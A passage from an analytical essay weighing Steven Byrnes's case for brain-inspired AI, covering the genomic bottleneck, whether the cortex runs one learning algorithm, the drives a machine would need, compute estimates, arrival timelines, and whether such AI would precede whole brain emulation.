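Even if experiments showed that every area of the cortex learns by the same rule, researchers would still have to discover that rule. Byrnes divides building a brain-like AI into three jobs: working out the brain's learning algorithms, working out whichever other parts of the brain a machine needs, and writing, debugging and training the result. People who expect this to take centuries usually cite the brain's complexity, though the size of the human genome limits one kind of complexity.

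### What the genome can hold

The genome is a string of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits in all, or 775 megabytes. Suppose the genes listed the target of every synapse in the cortex. Picking out one neuron from 16 billion takes about 34 bits, since 2³⁴ is roughly 17 billion. On a common estimate the cortex has some 150 trillion synapses, so the list would need

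150 × 10¹² synapses × 34 bits ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 640 terabytes

A list of every neuron's targets, at 34 bits per target, would take about 820,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Even if every neuron chose its targets from only its nearest 10,000 neighbours, which would cut each target to 13 bits, the list would still be more than 300,000 times too long. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate the list at 260 terabytes.

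The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a yes-or-no entry for every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds around 200 million.

Human genes therefore cannot specify every connection in the cortex. They must supply rules for growing it, and chance and learning determine the rest. But these rules need not be simple. At 40 characters a line, the genome's 775 megabytes would be about 19 million lines of code. Most of that has nothing to do with the cortex, but even 1% of it would be 190,000 lines, which would be very hard to decipher without documentation.

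Nor does it show that the cortex starts without knowledge, because a short set of rules can carry a surprising amount.

### Zador's bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did much the same calculation as Byrnes and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) says the genome is at least a million times too small to specify the brain's wiring, though his own figures give about half that. He calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Zador thinks evolution has encoded its most useful discoveries in the genome as wiring rules, and that these rules account for most of what animals do.

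Zador's evidence is how soon animals become competent. A colt walks within hours and a spider is ready to hunt at birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a pup raised by foster parents of the other species still digs burrows shaped like those of its own species. He also argues that evolution favors early competence, because a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, other things being equal.

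Other things aren't equal for humans, who, as Zador says, may spend more time learning than any other animal. His examples also concern whole animals, so the useful wiring may lie outside the cortex. His best cortical example is the face area, which he treats as innate scaffolding, but the study of monkeys raised without seeing faces has since made that harder to believe.

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small "genome" could hold working knowledge. They used a large network with about 636,000 adjustable numbers that reads handwritten digits, and a small network with about 2,000 that served as its genome. The small network takes the labels of any two units in the large one and returns the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the whole large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the result, used the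 small one to generate a new large one, and repeated this 500 times.

The generated network read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, against about 98% for an ordinary network after full training. When the small network compressed the large one 1,038-fold, accuracy was 79%. On a video game, compressing the network about 3,500-fold barely reduced performance. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar success with modular networks, where a small network generated the connections between modules and the resulting network was also more robust to disturbance.

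This is good evidence that the genome's size does not rule out inherited knowledge in the cortex, but weaker evidence that such knowledge exists. Every unit in the experiment had its own label for the rules to refer to, and neurons in a patch of cortex have no such labels if neighbouring neurons mix their inputs at random. The training also passed what was learned in one "lifetime" straight into the next genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

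Another of their results supports Byrnes. On a set of small colour photographs, networks with inherited wiring started far ahead, then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random weights, so the inheritance only replaced some of the training. If the cortex is like this, engineers who copied only its learning rule would need more computing time to make up for the missing inheritance. Results with a simulated cheetah were less favourable to him, because they showed that inheritance can affect what a learner ends up learning, as well as how soon. Random starts often led the cheetah to odd gaits, such as sliding along on its back, while the inherited wiring produced ordinary running that adapted better when the researchers raised gravity by half.

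Zador doesn't think the rules have to be messy either, and suggests that the bottleneck favours generic rules over specialised ones. He cites the similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex. The human genome is only average in size for a mammal, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger, so a small genome may be an advantage as well as a limit. Zador and Byrnes could both be right that the recipe is short and still disagree about what it contains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the genome has to hold both innate assumptions and the means to learn, and the genome's size doesn't show how the space is divided between them.

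### One principle or many?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 post about how suddenly superintelligent AI might arrive, Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design fits in a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design.

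The chimpanzee argument shows that whatever lets people do science cannot have needed many new parts. Byrnes adds that the cortex and striatum, with a few neighbouring structures, make up 87% of the human brain by volume, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 45% of a crocodile's and 22% of a frog's, which suggests that more of the same tissue gives more flexible behaviour. But the chimpanzee argument limits only what evolution added recently. The base that people share with chimpanzees took half a billion years to evolve and could be arbitrarily complex. Zador makes nearly the same point about mice, and concludes that reaching the intelligence of a mouse is the hard part.

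Byrnes also argues that a general learner has to be simple, because only very broad regularities could apply even to quantum mechanics. The ones he lists include that patterns recur, that they tend to be local in time and space, and that things are made of other things. Zador mentions a theorem that no learning algorithm does well on every possible problem, so any useful one must build in assumptions about the world. This supports half of Byrnes's argument, but the theorem doesn't limit how many assumptions are needed. A regularity that can be stated in one sentence may also take a lot of machinery to implement. Hawkins's attempt to handle things made of other things needed coordinate systems, rotations and links between levels, and it still isn't finished. And the physicists who invented quantum mechanics had centuries of other people's mathematics to work with, so their brains' algorithm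 was only part of the reason they succeeded.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once held the opposite view. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He pointed to the 52 areas then usually counted in each half of the cortex, and compared the mind to a body, where removing the heart causes death rather than a loss of efficiency because the other organs depend on it. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one elegant idea would explain everything, which he said led each project to try a single idea and abandon it when it disappointed.

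The brain tolerates missing parts better than it should if those parts depended on each other as tightly as organs do. Children can lose half the cortex and still learn to speak, and Byrnes describes capable people who lack an amygdala or a whole cerebellum. Some parts are harder to do without. A person without a hippocampus, for example, cannot form new memories of events.

The count of cortical areas has risen from 52 to 180 since Yudkowsky wrote, as maps have improved. Byrnes's plan to copy the differences between areas from the neuroscience literature would work for large-scale connections, which anatomists record. It would work less well for learning rates or the training signals each area receives, because nobody has measured these for most areas.

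Attempts to build a working AI from theories of the cortex have so far failed. Byrnes says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations built on them are "unimpressive toy models". A correct and complete theory would yield a program that could see, talk and run a company, but no theory has done so after decades of work and billions of dollars.

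Byrnes argues that a long run of failures to find the cortical algorithm doesn't have to mean it is complicated, because simple ideas can also take a long time to find. His examples are the wheeled suitcase and causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what. He says causal inference confused researchers for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Past failures are therefore poor evidence of how close the answer is, which weakens the pessimists' case but doesn't show that the algorithm is simple.

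### The drives a machine would need

A cortex on its own makes predictions but has no drives. Byrnes sorts the drives that a steering subsystem might contain into three groups: those a machine needs to become generally intelligent; other human drives, such as sympathy, hunger and fear of spiders; and drives that no animal has but a programmer might invent, such as increasing a bank balance. Only the first group affects how soon a capable machine could arrive.

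Curiosity comes first in that group. Researchers found that rewarding curiosity helped AI programs win *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game on which earlier programs had made no progress. Byrnes thinks a machine needs this reward mainly at the start, when it knows nothing and has no other reason to look for information. Once it understands the world, it will look for information because information is useful.

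A machine driven only by curiosity might spend all its time finding patterns in clouds. So Byrnes suspects that it also needs a pull towards people and speech, like the bias that turns newborns towards faces. A rough detector of human speech would be enough, and engineers can already build one. He thinks a competent researcher might get the whole set of drives right after a couple of tries, or that doing so might be extremely hard.

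Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't need the other human drives, because people who lack some of them still have it. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and carried out elaborate plans, though their social instincts were very different from most people's. His other examples are people with autism or schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and few negative social emotions.

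This shows that none of the missing drives is essential on its own. A machine might still need some of them, because each of these people kept nearly everything else in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A sociopath who lacks guilt still grew up with hunger, pain, play and attention to voices. If evolution gave different parts of the cortex their own training signals, as Marblestone suspects, then the short list leaves out signals that nobody has noticed yet.

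Byrnes criticizes Hawkins for saying little about how to design the part of an AI that supplies its goals. As Byrnes paraphrases him, Hawkins argues that the cortex has no goals, so a copy of it would be as harmless as a map, and that all the troublesome urges come from older parts of the brain that nobody plans to copy. But a useful machine will have more than a copy of the cortex, because something must supply its goals. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in *A Thousand Brains*. Hawkins writes that the cortex's model of the world has no goals, but elsewhere that "we", meaning that same model, long for a better future while the old brain holds us back. Byrnes thinks every motive, including the wish to understand the universe, starts in the steering subsystem.

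Byrnes's short list is bad news for safety, which is where the dispute began. If sympathy isn't needed for competence, and nobody knows how the brain produces it, developers in a hurry will leave it out. The AI would then arrive sooner, but it would be more dangerous.

### The other learning parts

In Byrnes's scheme, the striatum learns as well as the cortex. He proposes that it uses a different method, in which its main neurons are trained to predict signals that are about to arrive. He thinks the whole striatum may run a single algorithm, but writes that nobody had used the term "striatal uniformity" before him. So even on the most favourable account, researchers need at least two learning algorithms and the connections between them.

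Byrnes does think a working AI could do without a counterpart to one large part of the brain, the cerebellum, since people can manage without one. He thinks it exists largely to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals, a problem computer chips don't have. That is plausible, but managing in daily life is much easier than inventing new science, which is the standard he sets elsewhere for human-level AI.

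### How big a computer?

Byrnes expects the hardware requirements to be low. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives 75% odds that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run an AI at human speed that is as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for a few years after the method for building it becomes widely known.

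He starts from a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on counting the spikes that reach synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second

Simulating each event takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Byrnes prefers the lower synapse count and one operation per event, which gives at most 10¹⁴. The graphics card can perform about 8.3 × 10¹³.

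Byrnes thinks the real requirement is lower still. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. Programmers who understood the cortex's algorithm could likewise run it without simulating neurons. Byrnes lowers his estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for this, though he says he is "stating this without justification". The principle is sound, but the size of the reduction depends on an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

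| Estimate | Operations a second | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| Median of 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |
| Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 12 million |

The forecasters were answering a somewhat different question, with a lower standard for human-level ability. Other methods widen the range. Scaling up from one simple account of what the retina does gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

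Raw speed may also be the wrong measure. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. Memory could also be a problem. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of useful information. In 2024 he raised that limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the machine, but he stands by his odds. Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory required.

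Most of this disagreement matters little for the date of arrival. If training takes as long as 20 years of childhood and education, or about 630 million seconds, then 10¹⁴ operations a second comes to 6.3 × 10²² operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4 in 2022. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the total is about three times GPT-4's, which large companies can easily afford. Only estimates near the bottom of the table would cause a delay. The lower figures do change who could build the machine. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could, and governments would struggle to keep track of them.

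### Scaling up

Byrnes expects the engineering to add "only a couple years" once the algorithm exists. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he thinks getting to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of work from when the new method first does anything impressive. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on scaling up today's kind of AI, the same step takes millions of person-years.

He reasons that something would have to cause a delay, and he can't think what. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in the papers on how the brain works, of which he estimates there are 100,000. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it well past that.

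A comment under the post disputes nearly every step. The commenter writes that the core of a modern language model is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet it took years of research to make a good one. In the commenter's view, early versions of a brain-like method would probably be less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, and closing that gap would take time. Board-game programs also took many years to get from decent human play to beating the champions. The commenter estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

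The commenter has the stronger argument on the general point that simple ideas can need long refinement. Byrnes answered part of it in a note added in July 2026, arguing that the long run of improvements to language models came from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not share. That may be right, but it assumes the point in dispute, that the new method will need little data and computing power from early on.

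Progress would also depend on how long each training run takes. Byrnes expects training from scratch to adult ability to take a couple of weeks, about 500 times faster than the 20 years a person needs. That would require many copies of the system to learn in parallel and pool what they learn, and the brain offers no example of this. If parallel learning works badly, each full test of a new idea could take months or years, and a couple of years would allow only a handful of tests.

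### Five to 25 years

Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years, as he gave it in January 2026, means between 2031 and 2051. He closed it with "Shrug".

If the engineering takes two years and the drives take a few tries, finding the learning algorithms takes up nearly all of the forecast's 5 to 25 years. He is much less definite about how long that will take. He sees no good reason to rule out success within 5 years or within 20, and says that it might also take 100.

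The forecast rests partly on measurements. The genome cannot list the cortex's wiring, cortical areas share most of their cell types, and auditory cortex can learn to guide vision. These findings make a discoverable algorithm more likely, but they don't show when it will be discovered. The claims that the algorithm is simple, that a few drives will be enough, and that the engineering will be quick are judgements supported by analogies with machine learning. The hardware estimate combines measured counts of synapses and spikes with a factor chosen by intuition.

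Byrnes bases his dates on precedent and on his own sense of the field. He notes that language models began in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012. These precedents are a fair reason not to rule out 2031. He doubts that anyone will get there sooner, based on what he has seen of current research.

A crude check is possible. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success from the record of failures alone: after n years without one, the chance of success in the next m years is

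m / (n + m + 1)

Counting from Mountcastle's 1978 essay gives n = 48, which puts the chance of finding the algorithm at about 9% in the next 5 years and 34% in the next 25. Byrnes's "probably" implies a chance above half, and he is forecasting a finished AI, not just the algorithm. But the rule treats every year alike, and research has grown enormously. If the next 25 years hold twice as much effort as the past 48, the same rule gives about 66%. Byrnes's forecast is therefore not unreasonable, but deriving it from the record requires an assumption about how fast the effort will grow.

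Byrnes presumably has better information than a rule like this provides, since he has spent years on theories of the cortex. But he says relatively little in this series about how the cortex's algorithm might work, because he thinks those details would help make AI powerful and do little to make it safe. He wishes people would stop looking for them until safety research has caught up. His position is consistent, but it leaves other people with little way to check his sense of how close the field is.

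## Would such an AI come before whole brain emulation?

A search for the cortical algorithm could take decades and still finish before whole brain emulation, because emulation requires so much work. Researchers would need to scan a brain, map its connectome, determine the properties of each cell and synapse, build a running model, and check that the model behaves like the original. They have done parts of this for worms and flies, but nobody has done all of it for any animal.

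Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025. Max Schons, who led that project, has since added his own estimates (Schons (2026), *Building Brains on a Computer*). Together they give roughly this picture:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest map showing synapses | Neurons recorded at once | Fullest simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 302 | whole nervous system, about ten times over | about half | simple behaviours in a simulated body |
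| Fruit fly | 140,000 | whole brain | cells in about the upper third of the brain | whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ (0.2%) | about 1 million | a column of 50,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ (0.00007%) | small samples from patients | 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

The fly maps are the field's best achievement. The newest, described in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the legs and wings. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Software did much of the tracing, but the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. An earlier map of a female fly's brain took 33 years of labour and 21 million images, which The Transmitter's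 *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) credits to Davi Bock's laboratory. Bock now wants to make the imaging method available across biology.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, from the temporal cortex, people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

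A whole human brain has about 1.4 million times the volume of that sample. To resolve synapses, a microscope has to record a point roughly every 10 nanometres in each direction. There are 100,000 such steps in a millimetre, so a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points. At two bytes a point, the data come to

1 mm³: 2 petabytes
whole brain: 2 petabytes × 1.4 million = 2.8 zettabytes

The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would leave about 22,000 petabytes, a large but not unreasonable amount to store.

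Checking the tracing is harder. Software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two into one, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. Schons says it can take 40 hours or more to correct one mouse neuron. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would take 3.4 trillion hours, or a year's work for 1.7 billion people. A recent Google tool called PATHFINDER reduces the work about 80-fold, which still leaves a year's work for 21 million people. Emulation therefore needs software that makes almost no mistakes, or neurons that are easier to tell apart.

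E11 Bio, a research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of proteins. Fluorescent antibodies then light up neighbouring neurons in different colours. The method relies on expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a polymer until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which electron microscopy mostly can't.

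These advances have quickly lowered estimates of what it would take to map a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the cost at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, over as long as 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and between $100 million and a few hundred million could be enough. But nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with the new methods, and a US programme aims to scan only a thirtieth of one by 2028.

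For emulations, as opposed to maps, Schons gives these optimistic figures:

| Emulation | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or young zebrafish | about $100 million | 2029 to 2034 |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s |

Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His figure for human emulation looks optimistic even by his own reckoning, since he estimates elsewhere that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any one person's memories, and a copy of a particular person would come later.

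### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome records how many synapses join each pair of neurons. It does not record how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how the best-known simulation of a whole fly brain got round this. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection by a single rule:

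strength from neuron j to neuron i = c × A

where A is the number of synapses from j to i, counted as negative if they are inhibitory, and c is the same for the whole brain. Twenty excitatory synapses therefore give a strength of 20c. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

Shiu's team had to fit only c. They adjusted it until sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Despite its crude neurons, the model then got 91% of 164 predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons stay silent until stimulated, it treats dopamine as just another excitatory signal, and it cannot learn.

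In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this fly can't form memories either, because nothing in the model changes its synapses. After the male fly's map came out in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly in the Beat Saber video had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. In some other demonstrations, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

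Hardware is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation therefore showed that a computer can handle a network of that size, but revealed little about how a human brain works. Schons estimates that a human emulation with simple neurons would need about 20,000 processors and 10¹⁹ operations a second. That speed is 100,000 times Byrnes's upper bound for a brain-inspired AI, but large AI companies could afford the hardware.

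The shortage of recordings is more serious, because researchers need them both to set a model's unknown values and to check the result. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which produces 20 million measurements a second, about 860,000 times fewer. Schons doesn't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the near term.

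The proposed way round this is to learn, in small animals, how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and then use the same method on larger brains. A collaboration between Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus has recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain. This project is a good test case, but Schons calls the general approach speculative.

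Learning is even harder to measure. The methods that image a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the synapse change over the following days. An emulation with perfect wiring but no rules for changing it might answer a question sensibly and not remember the question an hour later.

### Does understanding have to come first?

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", thinks that scanning has received too much attention. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, he criticised the best-known roadmap for emulation because it said little about system identification, which means treating a piece of the brain as a black box and working out how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers can't begin until they know which signals to measure. An engineer testing an unfamiliar chip, for example,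 knows to record whether each voltage is above or below a threshold and to ignore the chip's heat.

It is unclear which details of the brain researchers can safely ignore. Zanichelli and colleagues list several that might matter: glial cells (which support neurons), hormones, direct electrical links between neurons, and the spread of signalling molecules through the tissue. Koene suspects that the timing of spikes will be enough in most places, but that some will need more detail. Small details can have large effects. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in a male fly's brain are specific to males or differ from the female version, yet they help make the sexes behave very differently.

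Byrnes agrees with Koene and adds his own reason, which is easiest to see through an objection he raises. If you had a compiled program that factorises very large numbers, you could run it without knowing how it works. Decompiling it into readable code and then understanding the method would be much harder. So perhaps researchers could also run a brain without understanding it.

Byrnes answers that the program runs because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out each instruction. Nobody understands neurons that well, and he doubts that anyone will by studying cells alone, because the details that matter may be too subtle to notice unless one is looking for them. Researchers who knew the algorithm would know what to look for. For example, O'Reilly's theory of learning gives a role to two competing enzymes. If O'Reilly is right, someone building an emulation without knowing the theory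 might record the size of every synapse, leave out the enzymes, and produce an emulated brain that could not learn.

A model of the fly's visual system, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, partly supports this argument. Lappalainen and colleagues built the model, a network of about 45,000 neurons, from wiring data that did not include connection strengths or time constants. They assumed that the circuit detects motion and adjusted the missing values for each cell type until the network could estimate the speed and direction of movement in film clips. The simulated neurons then showed several response patterns that biologists already knew from real flies.

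Knowing what a circuit is for can make up for missing measurements. But Lappalainen and colleagues didn't need to know how the circuit detects motion, because training found a solution that fit the wiring. Researchers building an emulation might likewise need only a list of what each part of the cortex does, not the algorithm behind it. They could easily start such a list with the visual cortex, but would find it hard to complete for the prefrontal cortex.

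Koene's argument also depends on what counts as understanding. In the 2014 interview, he suggested that having a good model of something may be the same as understanding it. By that standard, researchers could understand every kind of neuron and still not know how the cortex learns French. In a later interview, as Byrnes reads it, Koene concluded that people would understand the brain's algorithms before they could emulate the brain. The need for system identification doesn't by itself show that understanding would come first.

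### The case for copying without understanding

Shiu's model of the fly brain is the best evidence for Robin Hanson's view that engineers could copy a brain cell by cell. The model made useful predictions from the fly's wiring without anyone having to explain the whole brain, though the team used an established fact about feeding to set the parameter c.

Flies may be unusually easy to emulate. Mineault notes that their wiring is very similar from one animal to the next and largely determines what each circuit does, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. If the cortex learns from scratch, leaving out its learning rules would be an especially serious mistake in an emulation.

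The worm *C. elegans* still has no convincing emulation, though its connectome dates from 1986. Sceptics of emulation often mention this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Koene says that the worm's neurons don't spike, and that its 302 cells are so different from one another that they are more like 302 separate brain regions. The worm also wriggles too much for researchers to record all its neurons. Because a human brain contains many cells of each type, researchers could study a sample of each and reuse the results. A uniform cortex would make this easier, so premise 1 helps emulators as well as the designers of brain-inspired AI.

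AI designers still have the easier task in two respects. They can replace a component they don't understand with anything that does its job, but an emulation has to reproduce the original, or the stored memories may no longer make sense. An AI also needs only a few drives, whereas an emulation has to copy the whole steering subsystem. Byrnes thinks that this subsystem contains a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, and that scientists carefully characterise about ten a year. At that pace, characterising them all would take centuries.

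### Imitating a brain from recordings

Another proposal is to record a great deal of a person's brain activity and behaviour, then train an artificial network to predict both, without simulating the cells. Supporters point out that it is usually easier to train a network to copy an existing one than to train it from scratch, and that a brain is in effect an already trained network. No one would have to understand the brain's algorithm or map its synapses.

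In a small example, Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of flies during courtship, and in each experiment switched off one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male. They trained a network with 23 matching units to predict the male's movements and song, setting a unit to zero when the matching type of neuron was switched off. The network was not trained on recordings of brain activity, but the activity of its units had a correlation of 35% with that of real neurons. This is a good start, but it also shows that a network can imitate behaviour while working quite differently inside.

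The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports Stanford University's plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The article also reports doubts about whether the model is feasible or would be useful.

Byrnes doesn't regard such a network as an emulation. If a person never thinks about a childhood event while the equipment is recording, the network can't learn it. Recordings would also miss much of what drives people, including pain, hunger and hormone levels, because the relevant signals come from deep in the brain or from the body.

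He also doubts that imitation would arrive first. If ordinary artificial networks can reach general intelligence, developers will train them on online video, which is abundant and much cheaper than brain recordings. If they can't, he thinks adding brain data won't get them there. The second half of this argument is weaker because it assumes that the obstacle is the kind of network. The obstacle could also be a lack of information about how people think, and brain recordings might supply some of that, though they would have to be far better than today's.

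### Would better maps put emulation first?

Byrnes made his largest concession to emulation in 2023, when he argued that a map of the cortex's connections would mostly record what one brain had learned. Faster mapping would therefore help emulation a lot but reveal little about the cortical algorithm.

If someone had mapped a complete human connectome before anyone understood the cortex, researchers could later use that understanding both to build a brain-inspired AI and to complete the emulation. Byrnes thought the two might arrive at nearly the same time, and that a lucky and very secretive project might even be the only one with emulations for a few years. He still didn't expect emulation to automatically come first, because the scan might have missed something essential, or an adult's memories might not transfer easily to a chip or an unfamiliar body.

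Byrnes also wrote that it wasn't crazy to hope for complete maps of primate brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s. An engineer from the Princeton group behind the map of the female fly's brain replied that even a mouse map within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. So far the engineer has been closer to right. The automated methods Byrnes was counting on have improved since, but a primate map by 2029 now looks out of reach.

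Some people who worry about AI would rather nobody worked towards emulation. One critic argued to Byrnes that any project capable of emulating a person would have dangerous abilities well before it finished, for example in a rough emulation that could learn. Byrnes agrees about projects that aim for a complete emulation, but makes an exception for brain mapping. He thinks small studies have already measured nearly everything that a large map could reveal about how a patch of cortex works. He wants maps of the wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which might show where human kindness comes from. The critic was unsure whether a project that only made maps would speed up AI. Neither expects emulation to come first.

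### If the cortex is not so simple

Which comes first depends mainly on whether people building emulations need the algorithm. Suppose it takes s years to find. Byrnes allows about two more years to build an AI, so the AI would arrive after about s + 2 years. Suppose also that mapping a brain and learning how its cells behave takes c years, and that producing a working emulation then takes another e years.

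If emulators need the algorithm, the emulation arrives after

max(s, c) + e

years. This is later than the AI whenever e is more than two, however long the search for the algorithm takes. A complicated cortex would then delay both projects and leave their order unchanged.

If emulation doesn't need the algorithm, it arrives after c + e years, and either technology could come first. Schons's optimistic date makes c + e about 22 years, so the AI comes first only if someone finds the algorithm within 20. With his allowance for delay, c + e is 42 to 72 years, which extends the deadline to 40 to 70. The crude rule of succession applied earlier to Byrnes's forecast gives a 29% chance of success within 20 years and 59% within 70, if research effort doesn't grow. These odds are too rough to rely on, but they are well short of the near-certainty with which Byrnes and his critic dismiss emulation.

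If the cortex uses half a dozen algorithms, s grows somewhat, and separate teams could work on them at the same time. If each of the 180 areas has its own method, s could be centuries. Emulation would also need more measurement, but money can speed that up, and it doesn't require new ideas. Evolved knowledge in the cortex would favour emulation too, since a scan would copy it along with everything else.

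Which comes first also depends on where the cortex's complexity lies. If the cortex learns by complicated rules inside its synapses, emulators will struggle to describe those rules too, so a hard algorithm will probably mean a hard emulation. If the synapses are simple and the complexity lies in wiring that differs from area to area, a scan will capture the difficult part. Horton and Adams expect something close to this second case, with circuits that researchers have to describe one area at a time. That case is the most plausible way for emulation to come first, but it requires premise 5 and either premise 1 or premise 3 to fail.

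## Does the progress of large language models change the question?

Brain-inspired AI might arrive before emulation but after an AI that copies no brain. Large language models, which are trained mostly on human-written text, are the leading candidate for such an AI. "Early" can therefore mean earlier than emulation or earlier than any other capable AI, and the five premises bear almost entirely on the first comparison. If the cortical algorithm takes 15 years to find and a brain scan takes 40, brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation, as the premises imply. But if language models match human abilities in five years, it would arrive ten years after them.

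For the cortical route to produce capable AI first, the other routes must also stall. Byrnes thinks they will and argues for this separately.

### What language models show about simple learners

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a design from 2017. A program cuts text into words or parts of words and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a two-step block. In the first step, called attention, the block updates each word's list with information from the words before it. It scores every earlier word for relevance, then turns the scores into shares by the same soft competition that Douglas and Martin proposed for the cortex.

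Suppose the text so far is "The dog dropped the bone because it", and the block is processing "it". If "dog" scores 3, "bone" 1 and "dropped" 0, and we ignore the other words, their shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so "it" takes on mostly information about the dog. In the second step, a small network like the photograph classifier processes each word separately.

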